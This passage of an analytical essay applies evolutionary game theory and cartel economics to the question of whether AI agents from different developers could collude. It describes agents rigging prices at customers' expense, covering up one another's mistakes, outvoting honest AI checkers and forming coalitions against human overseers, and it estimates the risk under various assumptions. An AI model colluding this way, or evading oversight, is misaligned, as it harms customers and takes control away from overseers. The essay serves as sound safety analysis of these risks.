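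This use of the formula assumes that coalitions form and fail much more slowly than the balance of power inside them shifts. It also assumes that each developer's agents stay united, but a united group can still be a bad partner. Cooney and colleagues give cancer as a biological example of such a conflict between levels. Cells that multiply at the expense of their neighbours do well for a while, but the body they live in needs cells to limit their growth.

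### Hostility towards other groups

The threshold does not contain *h*, the amount each act of help takes from an outsider. If the outsider is a customer or an overseer outside the competing groups, selection favours cooperation at the same ratio of *b* to *c* however large the harm is. If the harm falls on rival groups, it can make cooperation easier to sustain, because the contest between groups depends on the difference in their payoffs.

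*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) models early human societies in which individuals differ in two inherited traits, altruism and parochialism. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce 0.02 for its group, which all 26 members share equally, so it gets back less than a tenth of what it gives up. *Parochial* individuals are hostile to other groups and miss out on the gains from peaceful contact with them. A tolerant person can gain up to 0.026 from this contact, so individuals can lose more by being hostile than by being altruistic. Only individuals who are both altruistic and parochial will fight. *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) describes the combination as "in-group love" together with "out-group hate".

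In each generation, each of the 20 groups meets another. The meeting is more likely to be hostile when the share of parochial members is higher, and a hostile meeting turns into war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. War kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. If one side is defeated, it also loses some of its other members, and the winners' offspring take the empty places.

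Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders could survive alone. Altruists who were not hostile to outsiders lost out to selfish members of their own group, and hostile individuals who would not fight gave up the benefits of peace. The two traits could spread together because groups with many fighters tended to conquer groups with few. The simulated population spent most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, individuals with both traits, called parochial altruists, made up about 4% of the population, and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, parochial altruists made up two thirds of the population, and three quarters of meetings were hostile. The switch from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations.

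Larger groups and more migration both reduced the number of parochial altruists, because they made the groups more alike. That agrees with the effects of *n* and *z* in the splitting model. In the warlike state, individuals made sacrifices for their own group and few groups traded, while in the peaceful state, groups traded profitably and few individuals made such sacrifices. This suggests that within-developer collusion and cross-developer coalitions may be alternatives. But the victims in this model are rival groups, and the model has no counterpart to a customer or a human overseer whom all the groups could exploit together.

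Choi and Bowles added that they had no evidence for genes of this kind, and that people can learn or unlearn hostility. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) write in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now consider the genetic version of the theory implausible. They tested a version in which preferences change within a lifetime or a few generations, using five studies with 1,121 participants. To separate the two traits, they first asked participants to divide money between themselves and a member of their own group. Participants then divided money between a member of their own group and a member of another, with nothing at stake for themselves.

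The second study recruited 193 fans of two rival German football clubs, Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04. Participants could keep their money or pay into a pool that helped fellow fans and hurt the other side. Altruism and parochialism each predicted higher payments after accounting for the other. The third study, of 425 American Democrats and Republicans, added a pool that helped one's own side without hurting anyone. Altruism predicted higher contributions to both pools, but the link was about four times as strong for the harmless one. Altruists in the second study may therefore have harmed rival fans largely because they had no other way to help their own side.

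Generosity to one's own group did not go together with hostility to others either. In the German and American samples, people who were more generous to their own group also tended to treat the other group more equally. Among the Nyangatom, a small-scale society in Ethiopia that regularly fights its neighbours, the two traits were unrelated. Nyangatom who lived near hostile groups were more altruistic than those who lived several days' walk away, as Choi and Bowles would predict, but no more parochial. In the last study, Americans were slightly more parochial when they saw more conflict between two groups, but no more altruistic.

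These results are about people, and the comparisons do not prove that conflict caused the differences. They do suggest that cohesion and harm to outsiders should be measured separately. Competition between developers might make each developer's agents cooperate more with one another without making them more willing to harm anyone else. The same Americans were more parochial towards some groups than towards others, whereas Choi and Bowles had treated parochialism as one fixed attitude to all outsiders. Agents that treat a rival developer's agents badly might still treat customers well, or the reverse, so a single test of their willingness to harm outsiders would not be enough.

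## When cooperation crosses group boundaries

In the splitting model, individuals deal only with members of their own group. AI agents in a market would also trade and negotiate with agents from other developers. This could weaken cooperation among agents from the same developer, or extend it to agents from other developers. Theorists study such questions with *structured populations*, in which who meets whom, or who copies whom, is not random.

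### Neighbours on a network

Some structured populations have no groups, only neighbours. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, placed each individual at one point of a fixed network. Each individual plays the donation game with all its neighbours, and helps either every one of them or none. They found that natural selection favours cooperation, to a good approximation, if

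*b*/*c* > *k*,

where *k* is the average number of neighbours. If help costs 1 and is worth 3, cooperation can spread on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a square grid, where everyone has four.

The rule depends on how strategies spread. At each step a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with higher earners more likely to win. Offspring settle next to their parents, so cooperators tend to cluster. When a cooperator and a defector on the grid compete for the same place, under weak selection the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its three other neighbours than the defector does. That extra cooperator adds *b* to its earnings, while helping all four neighbours subtracts 4*c*, so the cooperator earns more than the defector if *b* exceeds 4*c*.

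The result depends on how strategies spread. If a random individual keeps its own strategy or imitates a neighbour's, the threshold rises to *k* + 2. If individuals with high payoffs reproduce first and their offspring replace a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation. A cooperator at the edge of a cluster then competes with the defector next to it, which already benefits from the cooperator's help. Both have the same number of cooperating neighbours on average, but only the cooperator gives something up to help others.

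The number of neighbours used in the rule can be smaller than the number of connections each individual has. *Temporal assortment of cooperators in the spatial prisoner's dilemma* describes simulations in which cooperators often took over a grid where each individual had four neighbours, even though *b*/*c* was 4 or less. The paper attributes this to organisms being active at different times, which left each with fewer neighbours at any moment. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, use an "effective degree" to measure the effective number of neighbours on networks whose connections differ in strength.

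An AI agent that can contact thousands of others but interacts almost entirely with three would therefore have a small *k*. The rule does not depend on whether those three share its developer. This complicates Drexler's advice to limit communication. Cutting every channel between agents should make collusion harder, but cutting most of them might leave each agent with a few regular partners, the arrangement in which cooperation spreads most easily.

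### Two pools and a chance to help

*Boundary fluidity* is how often members of different groups interact, compared with members of the same group. It is separate from how many partners an agent has. It also differs from migration, because two agents can do business every day without either one changing groups or copying the other's strategy.

*The evolution of universal cooperation* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2023) studies the effect of fluidity, starting with two groups of four agents. Each round, every agent receives one unit, which it can keep or put into one of two pools. A unit in the agent's own group pool becomes 2 units, which the group's four members share equally. This pool is a *club good* because only members benefit. A unit in the common pool becomes 3 units, which all eight agents share equally. This pool is a *public good* because everyone benefits. The contributor gets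 back only 0.5 units from the club good or 0.375 from the public good, so at this stage every agent earns more by keeping its unit.

Each agent then receives another unit and meets a partner. It can keep the unit or give it up so that the partner receives a larger benefit. *Universal cooperators* contribute to the common pool and help anyone else who contributes to it. *Parochial cooperators* contribute to their own group's pool and help only other parochial cooperators in that group. Free-riders neither contribute nor help.

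Conditional help makes contributing worthwhile. Suppose help is worth 3 to the partner. A free-rider among seven universal cooperators gains 0.625 by keeping its first unit, but it ends the helping stage with 1 unit instead of 3. The table shows each agent's average earnings per round if all eight behave alike.

| Everyone is a | Partners always from own group | Partners from own group half the time |
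|---|---|---|
| Universal cooperator | 6 | 6 |
| Parochial cooperator | 5 | 4 |
| Free-rider | 2 | 2 |

Universal cooperation is best for everyone, but it is easy to exploit. If one group pays only into the common pool and the other only into its own, each member of the generous group gets 1.5 from the pools and each member of the other group gets 3.5. If agents never meet the other group, the generous ones cannot respond.

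Contact between groups changes which strategy attracts more help. Suppose each group has two universal and two parochial cooperators. If agents meet only members of their own group, both types have a one in three chance of meeting someone who will help them. If half of all meetings are with the other group, the chance falls to one in six for a parochial cooperator and rises to five in twelve for a universal cooperator.

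Gross and colleagues let agents copy successful strategies from anywhere in the population and calculated which strategies would be common in the long run. When help was worth 7, parochial cooperation prevailed without contact between groups, and universal cooperation prevailed when half of all meetings were between groups. When help was worth only 2.5, parochial cooperation again prevailed without contact, but contact led to free-riding. So if agents can do little for one another, contact between different developers' agents could break up collusion among each developer's own agents without creating a coalition across developers.

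Help also has to go to the right agents. In simulations with more strategies, some agents contributed but never helped anyone. They earned more than agents that did both, and cooperation could collapse unless the others noticed and stopped helping them.

### The experiment with people

Gross and colleagues then had 336 people play the same game in 42 sessions, with two groups of four in each. The sessions lasted 20 rounds, a unit was worth one euro, and help was worth 3 units. In half of the sessions, participants met only members of their own group in the helping stage. In the other half, they were equally likely to meet someone from either group. They could see the partner's group and which pool, if any, the partner had chosen. They could not talk to each other, follow one person from round to round, or directly return a favour in the same round.

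Universal cooperation rose from 52% without contact to 73% with it, and parochial cooperation fell from 37% to 20%. Free-riding did not change significantly, so contact mainly changed whom people cooperated with rather than how often they cooperated. Consistent with this, people helped both kinds of cooperator about equally when there was no contact, but favoured universal cooperators when there was.

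The 52% is much higher than expected from the simulations, which predicted that parochial cooperation would prevail without contact. Participants who were more generous in a separate task were more likely to choose the common pool in both conditions. AI agents might start from a higher or lower level than people, depending on their training, and the size of the increase might also differ.

### More groups in the same population

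Gross and colleagues simulated larger populations of 128 agents, split into 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 equal groups. Each additional group lowered the share of universal cooperators by 1.2%, averaged over many levels of contact and values of help. Parochial cooperation became more common and could survive when help was worth less.

By this measure, adding one or two developers would make little difference. The comparison also changes group size, from 64 members each when there are two groups to four each when there are 32. In separate simulations of eight groups, increasing each group from 4 to 64 members made universal cooperation more common, so the shrinking groups probably account for part of the 1.2%.

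The simulations' assumptions about who meets whom matter more for AI. Fragmentation favoured parochial cooperation when agents met their own group more than half the time. If 128 agents met entirely at random, about 50% of an agent's meetings would be within its group when there were two groups, but only about 2% when there were 32. With 32 groups, the share can stay above half only if something steers agents strongly towards their own group. A company that runs a whole supply chain on one developer's agents would do that, but an open marketplace would not.

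### Who counts as everyone

Gross and colleagues treat universal cooperation as the desirable outcome and suggest that more exchange between groups could help people deal with pandemics and climate change. This recommendation depends on who is in the game, because "universal" cooperation includes all the players but may not include everyone affected.

Suppose the eight players are AI agents, four from each of two developers, and contributing to the common pool means supporting a price floor. A price floor fits the model fairly well because it works better when buyers can't turn to a seller who has stayed out. If all eight agents contribute, they gain 16 units in total. If each contribution also costs customers 3 units, the customers lose 24. Cooperation among all the agents is then collusion across developers at the customers' expense. If agents behaved like the participants in the experiment,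 contact between the two developers' agents would increase cross-developer collusion from 52% to 73% and reduce within-developer collusion from 37% to 20%.

Suppose one group is four humans and the other is four AI agents. The common pool benefits both groups, and contact gives the agents a reason to support it instead of an AI-only pool. Someone who wants to protect people should therefore keep groups of AIs apart from each other but bring them into contact with groups of humans.

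A real economy would contain humans as well as agents from several developers. Gross and colleagues did not model groups nested inside larger groups, but their payoffs suggest that an AI agent could have a strong incentive to cooperate with other developers' agents and only a weak one to cooperate with humans. Suppose 50% of an agent's meetings are with agents from its own developer, 45% are with other developers' agents and 5% are with humans. If it cooperates only with its own developer's agents, it can receive help in half of its meetings. If it cooperates with all AIs, it can receive help in 95% of them. Including humans adds only the last 5%.

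The share of meetings would matter less if human help were worth much more than help from another agent. People could offer computing power, legal protection or permission to keep operating, and withhold these from agents that worked against them. But they would have to know which agents those were. Participants in the experiment saw what their partners had done, whereas customers may not know that a price is rigged.

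In the story about the tribe and the two colonising nations, the nations dealt with each other far more often than with the tribe, so each had more to gain from the other's goodwill. The tribe would have been safer if the nations had rarely met, or if both had depended on it.

### Favouring one's own group

Universal cooperation also requires that agents treat outsiders no worse than their own group. *Evolution of in-group favoritism* (Fu, Tarnita and colleagues, 2012) models a population in which everyone interacts equally often with everyone else, regardless of group. Each individual has one probability of helping members of its own group and another of helping outsiders. Individuals copy both the strategy and the group of successful members of the population. Successful groups therefore grow, but groups never fight or replace one another as units.

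In the simulations, most individuals ended up either helping nobody or helping only their own group. In a large population with weak selection and rare changes of strategy, selection favours helping only one's own group if

*b*/*c* > [*v*(*v* + 2)² + *m*(*v*² + 3*v* + 3)] / [(*m* − 1)*v*(*v* + 2)],

where *m* is the number of groups and *v* is the average number of random moves between groups per generation. With two moves per generation, the benefit must exceed the cost 7.3 times for two groups, 3.5 times for four and 2.1 times for twelve. More groups make favouritism easier to sustain, as they did for cooperation in the splitting model, although here there is no competition between whole groups.

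The effect of random moves is less regular. With twelve groups, the threshold falls from 4.4 at one move every two generations to about 2 at four moves per generation, then rises to 5.8 at fifty. If nobody moves at random, everyone eventually joins the same group, and defectors can exploit all the others. If people move too often, group membership no longer indicates how someone will behave. In Harvard Gazette's *The positives of playing favorites* (2012), Fu says flexible identity lets people "vote with their feet". Businesses would do much the same if they switched to whichever developer's agents earn the most.

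Groups that show this kind of favouritism can still form a coalition. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment during the 2008 US presidential election, in which supporters of Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton were strongly biased against each other during the Democratic primary. The bias disappeared once they had a common opponent in the general election. Agents that favour their own developer's agents in ordinary trade might likewise unite against an overseer that threatened them all.

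In *Evolutionary models of in-group favoritism*, Masuda and Fu (2015) reviewed such models and concluded that favouritism evolves only under particular conditions. AI agents therefore won't necessarily favour agents from their own developer just because they can recognise them, and experiments are needed to find out whether current models do.

Whether agents cooperate across groups depends partly on what they know about outsiders. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) models individuals who play both within and across groups but share reputation information only within their own group. This promotes ingroup favouritism even though the groups are in regular contact. Two developers' agents could therefore trade constantly and still fail to form a coalition if neither side could learn how the other's agents had treated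 earlier partners. A public rating system for AI agents, though intended to help customers, might remove that obstacle to collusion.

Contact can also make group membership less important. *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited* (De, Gelfand and colleagues, 2015) found that, in its models, hostility to other groups falls sharply when individuals change location more often. In highly mobile populations, individuals are more likely to base their actions on whom they are dealing with than on which group the other belongs to.

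### When more groups mean less prejudice

*Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018) reports a result that seems to contradict Fu's. The simulation has 100 agents that play the donation game and build reputations between −5 and +5. Each agent belongs to a subpopulation that it cannot leave and has a level of prejudice between 0 and 1. Its group consists of the agents that share its subpopulation and its level of prejudice.

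Prejudice lowers the reputation an agent assigns to outsiders. The most successful rule in the simulations is to help only those whose reputation is at least as good as one's own. Suppose an agent following this rule has a reputation of 4 and a prejudice of 0.5, and meets an outsider whose reputation is also 4. The agent counts the outsider's reputation as only 2, so it refuses to help. Its own group accepts the refusal as justified, but the wider population does not, and the agent's reputation there falls.

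When Whitaker and colleagues let everything evolve, prejudice appeared within 10,000 generations, and agents came to deal mainly with their own group. Cooperation also spread, but mostly inside groups. Agents that were generous to outsiders lost out because few outsiders returned their help. None of this requires human psychology, and they suggest that prejudice could arise among autonomous machines too.

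They then started with a fully prejudiced population and varied the number of subpopulations. Average prejudice fell as that number rose, but only when about nine in ten interactions were with outsiders. Mutation occasionally produces a few agents without prejudice. If these agents all belong to one subpopulation, they can expect no help from outside it, but if they are spread across several, they are willing to help one another across those boundaries, and frequent contact with outsiders lets them benefit from this.

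When half of all interactions were inside the group, splitting the population 90/10 into two subpopulations produced much more prejudice than splitting it evenly. A profitable prejudice spread quickly through the small subpopulation, and then the large one copied it. An AI industry with one dominant developer and several small ones might therefore behave differently from one with the same number of equal developers. Copying could also help, since agents that learned from the whole population instead of their own group cooperated more and showed less prejudice.

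The agents in this model become less prejudiced towards one another, but this does not necessarily benefit someone outside all the groups, because it could make it easier for the agents to form a coalition. With many developers and frequent contact, reputation could hold together a large coalition against humans, just as it could support honest trade if humans were part of the same system.

### Number and contact as separate variables

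The results differ partly because the models measure different things, but mostly because they assume different things about contact between groups and about what an agent gets for helping an outsider. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) adds a case in which members of different groups never play together. Individuals repeatedly play the donation game within their own groups and can respond to what happened in the previous round. They occasionally imitate members of other groups.

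When individuals could reward and punish one another, dividing them into groups increased cooperation if its benefit was small and reduced it if the benefit was large, compared with a single mixed population of the same size. Successful cooperative groups attract imitators, which favours cooperation. But in a small group, an individual can improve its relative position by harming a neighbour, so strategies that aim never to earn less than a partner do better.

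| Model | Dealings with other groups | Reward for helping outsiders | Effect of more groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | Set by the researchers | Help from other universal cooperators | Less universal cooperation, if most meetings are inside the group |
| Fu and colleagues | As frequent as dealings inside the group | None | More favouritism |
| Whitaker and colleagues | About nine in ten | A better reputation among outsiders | Less prejudice |
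| Murase and colleagues | None | Does not arise | More or less cooperation inside groups, depending on the benefit |

To predict the effect of more AI developers, we therefore need to know how often their agents will interact. Two developers whose agents negotiate all day could form a coalition more easily than twelve whose agents never meet. A marketplace can also change how often agents interact without changing the number of developers, for example by letting agents choose their partners or by assigning them.

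The number of developers and the amount of contact between different developers' agents will often rise together unless someone limits that contact. When agents meet at random, dividing them among more developers makes more of their meetings cross a developer boundary, as with the twenty agents in the earlier example. Adding developers to an open market therefore also increases the contact that can sustain a coalition across them.

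## How large a coalition must be and how hard it is to hold together

Unlike the evolutionary models, the economic theory of cartels usually assumes that each seller calculates whether keeping to an agreement is more profitable than cheating. On that assumption, large cartels are harder to hold together than small ones, which favours having many developers. The size of this advantage depends on how quickly members can detect cheating and how many agents a coalition needs.

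### The patience a cartel needs

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets out the standard model. Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product at the same cost and compete repeatedly. If all of them charge the collusive price, they split a profit of π equally in each period. If one slightly undercuts the others, it takes all of π for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, and nobody earns any further profit. The *discount factor* δ is today's value of one unit of profit in the next period, so patient sellers have a δ close to 1.

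- Keeping to the price is worth π/*n* + δπ/*n* + δ²π/*n* + … = (π/*n*)/(1 − δ).
- Undercutting is worth π.
- Keeping to the price is at least as good if 1/*n* ≥ 1 − δ, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

| Sellers | Lowest discount factor | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 11% |

In a larger cartel, each member has a smaller share of the market, so it can take more customers from the others by cheating and has less to lose if the cartel collapses.

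A period here is the time the others take to respond, which can be very short. If sellers discount the future at 10% a year, two of them can sustain the price even if each takes seven years to react to a cut. Five can sustain it with a delay of about two years and four months, and ten with a little over a year. Pricing software that checks rivals' prices every hour would meet the condition even for a thousand sellers. So the patience requirement gives outsiders little protection from agents that can see one another's prices, unless something makes those agents care only about the near future.

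Rapid innovation could have that effect. Ivaldi and colleagues consider an outside innovator that drives the existing sellers out of the market with probability ρ in each period. The sellers then discount future profits by (1 − ρ)δ per period instead of δ, and once ρ reaches 1/*n*, the cartel cannot last however patient its members are. A 15% chance of displacement per period would rule out a cartel of ten but not one of five. New model releases might shorten an agent's horizon in the same way, though perhaps not if its successor is likely to continue the arrangement.

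Another limit of the condition is that it shows only whether a cartel could last. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that theory offers little guidance on whether sellers will collude at all. Competing in every period is always another possible outcome. They also found little research on whether more sellers find it harder to agree on a price, though it seems natural that they would.

### Detecting a cheat

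So far every seller can see a price cut. Suppose instead that two sellers each see only their own sales, and that in some periods no customers turn up at all. A seller with no sales cannot tell whether its rival has cheated. If it always assumed bad luck, the rival could undercut it freely, so it has to start a price war after any period without sales, even though sometimes nobody has cheated. If customers fail to appear with probability μ, collusion requires

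δ ≥ 1/[2(1 − μ)].

If customers are missing in one period out of five, the threshold for collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and if they are missing half the time or more, collusion is impossible. Smaller fluctuations may not help outsiders. In a model of sellers with limited capacity, Garrod and Olczak (2017) found that members can detect cheating perfectly from their own sales and prices if demand is steady enough.

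Buyers can slow down retaliation as well as hide information. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government buying vaccines in bulk to break up collusion. When auctions are large and rare, a bidder gains more by undercutting the others, and they must wait longer to punish it. Drexler's advice to give AI systems one-off decisions relies on the same logic.

### Unequal partners

The model also assumes identical sellers, but agents from different developers will differ in patience, cost and ability. Such differences often make collusion harder, though cartels have several ways to overcome them.

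A seller with a share *s* of the collusive profit will keep to the collusive price if it is patient enough, meaning that its discount factor is at least 1 − *s*. If two sellers have discount factors of 0.4 and 0.7 and split the profit equally, the impatient one will cheat. If it gets 60% instead, it will stay, and the patient one will still accept the other 40%. By the same arithmetic, some division of the profit will satisfy all *n* sellers whenever their average discount factor is at least 1 − 1/*n*. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* (Obara and Zincenko, 2017) proves more generally that collusion is possible if and only if the average discount factor exceeds a threshold, even when sellers have limited capacity. The shares can also change over time. In the model in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu, 2024), the impatient firms start with the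 largest share of the market and gradually give it up to the patient ones.

A cartel could therefore survive one developer with short-sighted agents if the others were willing and able to make cooperation worthwhile for those agents. AI agents may be bad at this. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that pairing a patient pricing agent with a short-sighted one roughly halved the price increase.

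Cost differences make a cartel harder to hold together because the lower-cost seller has less to fear from a price war. Suppose customers will pay up to $10, and two sellers have unit costs of $4 and $5. In a price war, the lower-cost seller can charge just under $5 and keep the whole market at a profit of nearly $1 a unit. If the two split the market equally, the cartel needs a discount factor of at least 0.6, compared with 0.5 if their costs were equal. Giving the lower-cost seller about 55% of the market reduces this to about 0.55.

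*Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry* (Miklós-Thal, 2008) showed that the difficulty depends on the punishment being mild. If the other seller responds to cheating by charging $4, the lower-cost seller can't earn anything either, and the threshold returns to 0.5. This threat is a little strange, because the other seller would lose $1 on every unit it sold. But with three or more sellers, the rest could take turns holding the price down.

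Cost differences can even help a cartel whose members can pay each other. In the example, the two sellers make an average of $5.50 a unit if they split the market at $10. If the cheaper one supplies everybody, they make $6 a unit, and it can pay the other to stay idle. Miklós-Thal found that unequal costs generally make collusion easier under these conditions. Real cartels have used such payments. Members of the lysine cartel that sold more than their allotment compensated the others by buying from them. An undercover detective posing as a New York waste-haulage executive paid more than $790,000 in dues and compensation to other hauliers. AI agents that can transfer money or computing time might compensate each other in the same way, so a gap in ability between developers' models is weak protection against collusion.

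### Experiments with people

In laboratory experiments, smaller groups do seem to collude more. In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) had participants act as firms that choose how much to produce, where producing less raises the price for everyone. Markets with two firms were more collusive than markets with four. In *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) combined earlier studies with two new experiments on 368 participants, and found that collusion fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four.

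Pairs and four-firm markets still behaved differently with more practice, when Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let participants play for 1,200 periods. Pairs slowly became collusive, but none of the four-firm markets did so permanently, and average output in the four-firm markets stayed above what firms would produce if each maximised its own profit.

It is less clear that the number of firms is itself the cause. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, pointed out that adding firms to the usual Cournot game also changes the payoffs. With two firms, full collusion earns each firm 32 more points a round than ordinary competition, and a firm that then cheats gains another 36. With four firms, the figures are 144 and 225. The gain from colluding, as a fraction of the gain from cheating, therefore falls from 0.89 to 0.64.

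To separate the two effects, Hanaki and Masiliūnas made each firm's payoff depend on the average rather than total output of its rivals. This kept the ratio at 0.64 whether a market had two, three or four firms. They ran both versions with 360 participants over 20 rounds. The usual version again produced more collusion in smaller markets. In the adjusted version, the number of firms had no direct effect on average output or profit, although both very collusive and very competitive choices were more common in smaller markets.

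Adding developers may therefore help only to the extent that it gives each developer's agents more reason to cheat. It probably does in a market where each new seller shrinks the others' shares. But if agents are covering up one another's mistakes, adding participants might not change what any of them gains by informing, and the experiments give no reason to expect much protection from numbers alone. The experiments included at most four firms, so they don't show whether ten people could keep track of one another.

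Communication also helps firms collude. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, compared experimental markets in which participants could and could not talk. Talking raised profits for every number of firms they tested, though the gain did not rise or fall steadily with that number. Outside the laboratory, Davies and Olczak found that prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often of very different sizes. Garrod and Olczak (2017), in *Explicit vs tacit collusion*, suggest this is because a few similar firms can often collude without communicating, so they have little reason to risk an illegal agreement. Prosecuted cartels are a biased sample because they exclude undiscovered ones. Still, they suggest that four is "many" mainly for people who cannot talk, and most AI agents can send messages.

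### The advantage of staying out

A seller can also profit from a cartel without joining it. Members have to limit output to keep the price up, while an outsider can sell as much as it likes at the higher price. The economist George Stigler wrote in 1950 that someone promoting a merger can expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from the other firms.

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, worked out when this temptation breaks a cartel up. In their model, some of the firms in an industry form a cartel and choose the price that maximises their joint profit. The others take that price as given. All firms have the same costs, which rise more and more steeply with output. The table applies their numerical example to an industry of ten firms, with profit under full competition set at 100.

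| Firms in the cartel | Profit of a member | Profit of an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101.0 | 102.0 |
| 3 | 102.3 | 104.7 |
| 4 | 104.2 | 108.5 |
| 9 | 125.4 | 157.2 |
| 10 | 133.3 | – |

If all ten firms belong to the cartel, a member can raise its profit from 133.3 to 157.2 by leaving. Leaving a cartel of four raises a member's profit only slightly, from 104.2 to 104.7. Leaving a cartel of three lowers it from 102.3 to 102.0, because the departure reduces the price by enough to outweigh the benefit. No outside firm would gain by joining the three either, so a cartel of three is stable.

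d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that some stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. In their example it has three members in any industry of four firms or more, so its influence shrinks as the industry grows. Three firms out of four raise the price 16% above the competitive level, but three out of ten raise it by 2.3% and three out of twenty by 0.6%. This is about as favourable to diversity as cartel theory gets.

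The free-riding result rests on the strong assumptions that firms decide only once, so members cannot punish a firm that leaves, and that outsiders never try to influence the price. Posada showed in a later model that free riding also need not arise when firms sell different products. AI pricing agents show some sign of free riding. Lee (2026) found in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that the model that pushed prices up earned less than those that followed it.

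The incentive to free-ride depends above all on whether outsiders share in the gain. A price floor benefits every seller in the market, and weaker oversight might benefit every agent, including those that did nothing to weaken it. In those cases each developer's agents would do better to let others take the risk. A coalition that seized money or computing power could keep the proceeds for its members, and agents that stayed out would then get none of them.

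### An illustrative calculation

Cartel theory mostly concerns whether members will stay. For a coalition against an overseer, whether enough agents join in the first place may matter more. The following calculation uses invented probabilities to show how the answer depends on the number of agents needed.

One hypothetical industry has two developers with half of all agents each, and another has ten developers with a tenth each. In both, each developer's agents act as a group, which joins a harmful coalition with probability 0.1. On average, a tenth of all agents join in either industry.

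Suppose each developer supplies an equal share of the agents, and each developer's agents join a coalition independently with probability 0.1. If the coalition needs more than half of all agents, as it would to outvote the honest systems on a panel of AI checkers, then with two developers both sets of agents must join, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With ten developers, at least six sets must join, and the probability is only about 0.00015. But if a tenth of the agents is enough, as it might be for a cyberattack, any one developer's agents can do the harm. The probability that at least one developer's agents join is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 with two developers and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65 with ten.

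These figures, like the King's College London calculation, assume that developers' agents decide independently. Suppose instead that half the time a shared cause, such as a manipulative message that works on every model, determines every agent's choice. In those cases, all the agents join with probability 0.1 and otherwise none do. The rest of the time, they decide independently.

| Share of agents needed | Two developers, independent | Ten developers, independent | Two developers, shared cause half the time | Ten developers, shared cause half the time |
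|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| One fifth | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Three tenths | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| More than half | 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.055 | 0.050 |

When the coalition needs a majority, ten independent developers are nearly 70 times safer than two. With the shared cause, ten developers are only about 10% safer than two. Adding more would not help, because the shared cause alone contributes 0.05 to the risk. The similarity of the developers' models therefore matters far more here than whether there are ten developers or twenty. When a tenth of the agents is enough, the shared cause lowers the risk, because ten developers no longer provide ten separate chances for something to go wrong.

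The calculation leaves out bargaining. Real agents might refuse to join until enough others had promised to, and they might demand a larger share if the coalition could not succeed without them. The calculation also fixes the probability of joining at 0.1, but that probability could depend on the number of developers. If agents with a smaller share of the gain were less willing to join, and the probability fell to 0.02 with ten developers, the risk in the one-tenth case would drop from 0.65 to 0.18, about the same as with two developers.

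It also leaves out contagion, in which agents that have joined recruit others. Suppose that once any developer's agents have joined, the agents of each developer that stayed out get one further chance to join, with probability 0.2. The risk of a majority coalition becomes 0.046 with two developers and 0.032 with ten. If the probability of joining at that further chance is 0.5 instead, the risk becomes 0.10 with two developers and 0.37 with ten. Ten developers are then riskier than two even when the coalition needs a majority, because there are more developers where it can start.

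Finally, developers rarely have equal shares. Suppose one of the ten has 46% of the agents and the other nine have 6% each. The largest developer's agents need only one partner to reach a majority, so with independent choices and no recruiting, the risk is about 0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁹) = 0.061. That is roughly 400 times the risk with ten equal developers and six times the risk with two equal developers.

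## Whether the evolutionary models fit AI agents

AI agents can think about a deal before making it, as the sellers in cartel theory do. But people also keep the agents that earn money and replace the rest, which is closer to the evolutionary models. The results about groups, migration and contact apply to AI only if this replacement works roughly like the births and deaths in the models.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, built a small population in which it does. Twelve agents running on the same model each wrote a strategy for a version of the donation game. Each started with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds, half of them could give units to a partner, who received double the amount given. No two agents met twice, but a donor could see what its partner had last given and to whom, what that recipient had given before that, and so on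 for up to three rounds. The six richest agents survived, and six new agents replaced the rest after reading the survivors' strategies and writing modified versions. Each run lasted ten generations.

Over five runs per model, only populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became reliably richer, and even they failed in two runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little, and GPT-4o agents became less generous. In Claude's two failed runs, the first generation donated an average of 44% and 47% of its units, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful runs. All three models are long out of date, so their ranking matters less than the finding that twelve copies of one model can end up either cooperating or not, and that small differences at the start may decide which.

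### What the terms correspond to

| In the models | In the 2024 experiment | In deployed AI |
|---|---|---|
| What reproduces | A one-sentence strategy | A model, a prompt, or a strategy in an agent's memory |
| Payoff | Units at the end | Whatever makes someone keep or copy the agent |
| Who selects | A rule that keeps the richest half | Users, developers and the training process |
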